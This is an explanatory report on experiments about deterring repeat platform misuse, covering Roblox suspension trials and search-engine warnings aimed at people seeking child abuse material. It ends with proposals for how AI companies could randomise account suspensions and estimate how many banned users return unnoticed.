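Longer suspensions worked best on people with no earlier violations. In the first experiment, their reoffending fell by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for people with at least five. This fits the distinction between casual and determined users, although frequent offenders may also have had more spare accounts.

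The longer suspensions had little effect on how much people used Roblox overall. The company has already used the findings in its suspension policies, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*.

Roblox's results may not carry over to chatbots, because every sanction in the experiments began with a report from another user, and other users rarely report private chats.

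### Warnings to people searching alone

Two studies looked at search engines, where use is closer to a private chat. Google shows a warning when someone appears to be searching for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 it changed the warning in several countries to put less emphasis on how to report such material and more on the consequences of looking for it and where to get confidential help.

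In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared nine countries that got the new warning with five that had no warning before or after. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first to remove trends common to both. The new warning reduced the share of search sessions with a repeat attempt by 3.8 percentage points. The nine countries already had a warning, so this is the effect of improving its wording and design, not of introducing one.

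The study followed people only until the end of a session, which lasted a day at most. Google's records don't distinguish people who gave up from people who switched to the dark web. News events also disturbed the comparison for about two weeks, when a criminal case in Denmark apparently led many people there to search for related terms. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, recommend that companies introduce future warnings through randomised trials.

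Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, randomised warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. Ahmia blocks searches for abuse material and shows a warning with a link to a self-help programme. During a 70-day campaign, it used nine messages, showing one message all day on most days and a random mixture on every tenth day.

On the mixed days, all eight persuasive messages led more people to click for help than a neutral message did, and messages about the harm to children worked best. Over the whole campaign, clicks rose from 8.7 to 15.7 percent of warnings, though a clearer page layout probably accounts for some of the increase. The researchers detected no change in the share of searches that Ahmia blocked.

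Ahmia keeps its users anonymous and can't link searches by the same person. The study could therefore measure clicks but not reoffending, and one person may have seen several different messages.

### What AI companies could test

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned sanctions to users of an AI assistant. AI companies already have the systems to do this. OpenAI, for example, warns some users before it restricts or closes their accounts, so it could randomly vary the wording or timing of the warning.

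A company could help fill the biggest gap in the time calculation by randomly assigning suspensions of an hour, a day or a week, then recording how many people resume the forbidden use. This would give a rough estimate of how many people persist after each delay. The number who would work for 75 days on a project would be different, because waiting out a suspension takes no effort.

Like Roblox, the company would have to randomise people rather than accounts. Otherwise, one person could have an account in each group and use whichever was restored first. The company would also need to count violations across all linked accounts, starting from the first day of the sanction.

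An ineffective sanction can look effective if the company fails to link people's new accounts to their old ones. Suppose that 300 people reoffend after a short suspension and 300 after a long one, in groups of equal size. A long suspension gives people more reason to open a new account, so 100 of those who reoffend after it do so on accounts the company hasn't linked to them, compared with 20 after the short one. The company counts 280 reoffenders after the short suspension and 200 after the long one, and reports a 29 percent reduction even though the same number reoffended in both groups.

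A company could use an audit to estimate how many banned users return unnoticed. Testers would get banned, open new accounts using real evaders' methods, and count how many the company recognised. If it recognised 60 of 200, its detection rate would be about 30 percent. A company that caught 3,000 returning users a month could then estimate that about 10,000 had come back. With a test of that size, sampling error alone means the figure could be anywhere from roughly 8,000 to 13,000. The estimate would also be too low if real evaders were more careful than the testers.

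A second check would compare two detection methods. If payment details identify 400 returning users, similar requests identify 300, and 60 people appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{400\times300}{60}=2{,}000$$

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Careless evaders would probably appear on both, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate.

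For common violations, it should be easy to find enough people for a trial. Each group would need about 6,000 people to give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 20 to 18 percent. Anthropic banned an average of more than 60,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, as 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) calculated from the company's half-year total. Many of those accounts were probably registered in bulk, but the trial would need only a small share of them to belong to separate people.

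Randomising penalties can seem unfair, because some people get a longer suspension by chance. It is easiest to defend when nobody knows which length works better and both are mild. Roblox excluded extremely serious violations and anyone under 13 from its experiment. An AI company should also make appeals quick, since a false positive in the week-long group would lock an innocent person out for much longer than one in the hour-long group.

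Following people for months would also mean keeping sensitive records for longer. Umbach and colleagues could use only 90 days of detailed search data at a time because Google limits how long it keeps such data. A company could reduce the intrusion by deleting the conversations and recording only whether each person reoffended.

Trials are of little use for the rarest and most serious offences. If Anthropic had split the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected a drop in reoffending only if the rate fell from 20 percent to about 13 percent or lower. And no responsible company would randomly assign a lighter sanction to someone planning an attack. For those cases, companies would still have to rely on test teams and experts' guesses about how long such a person would keep trying.
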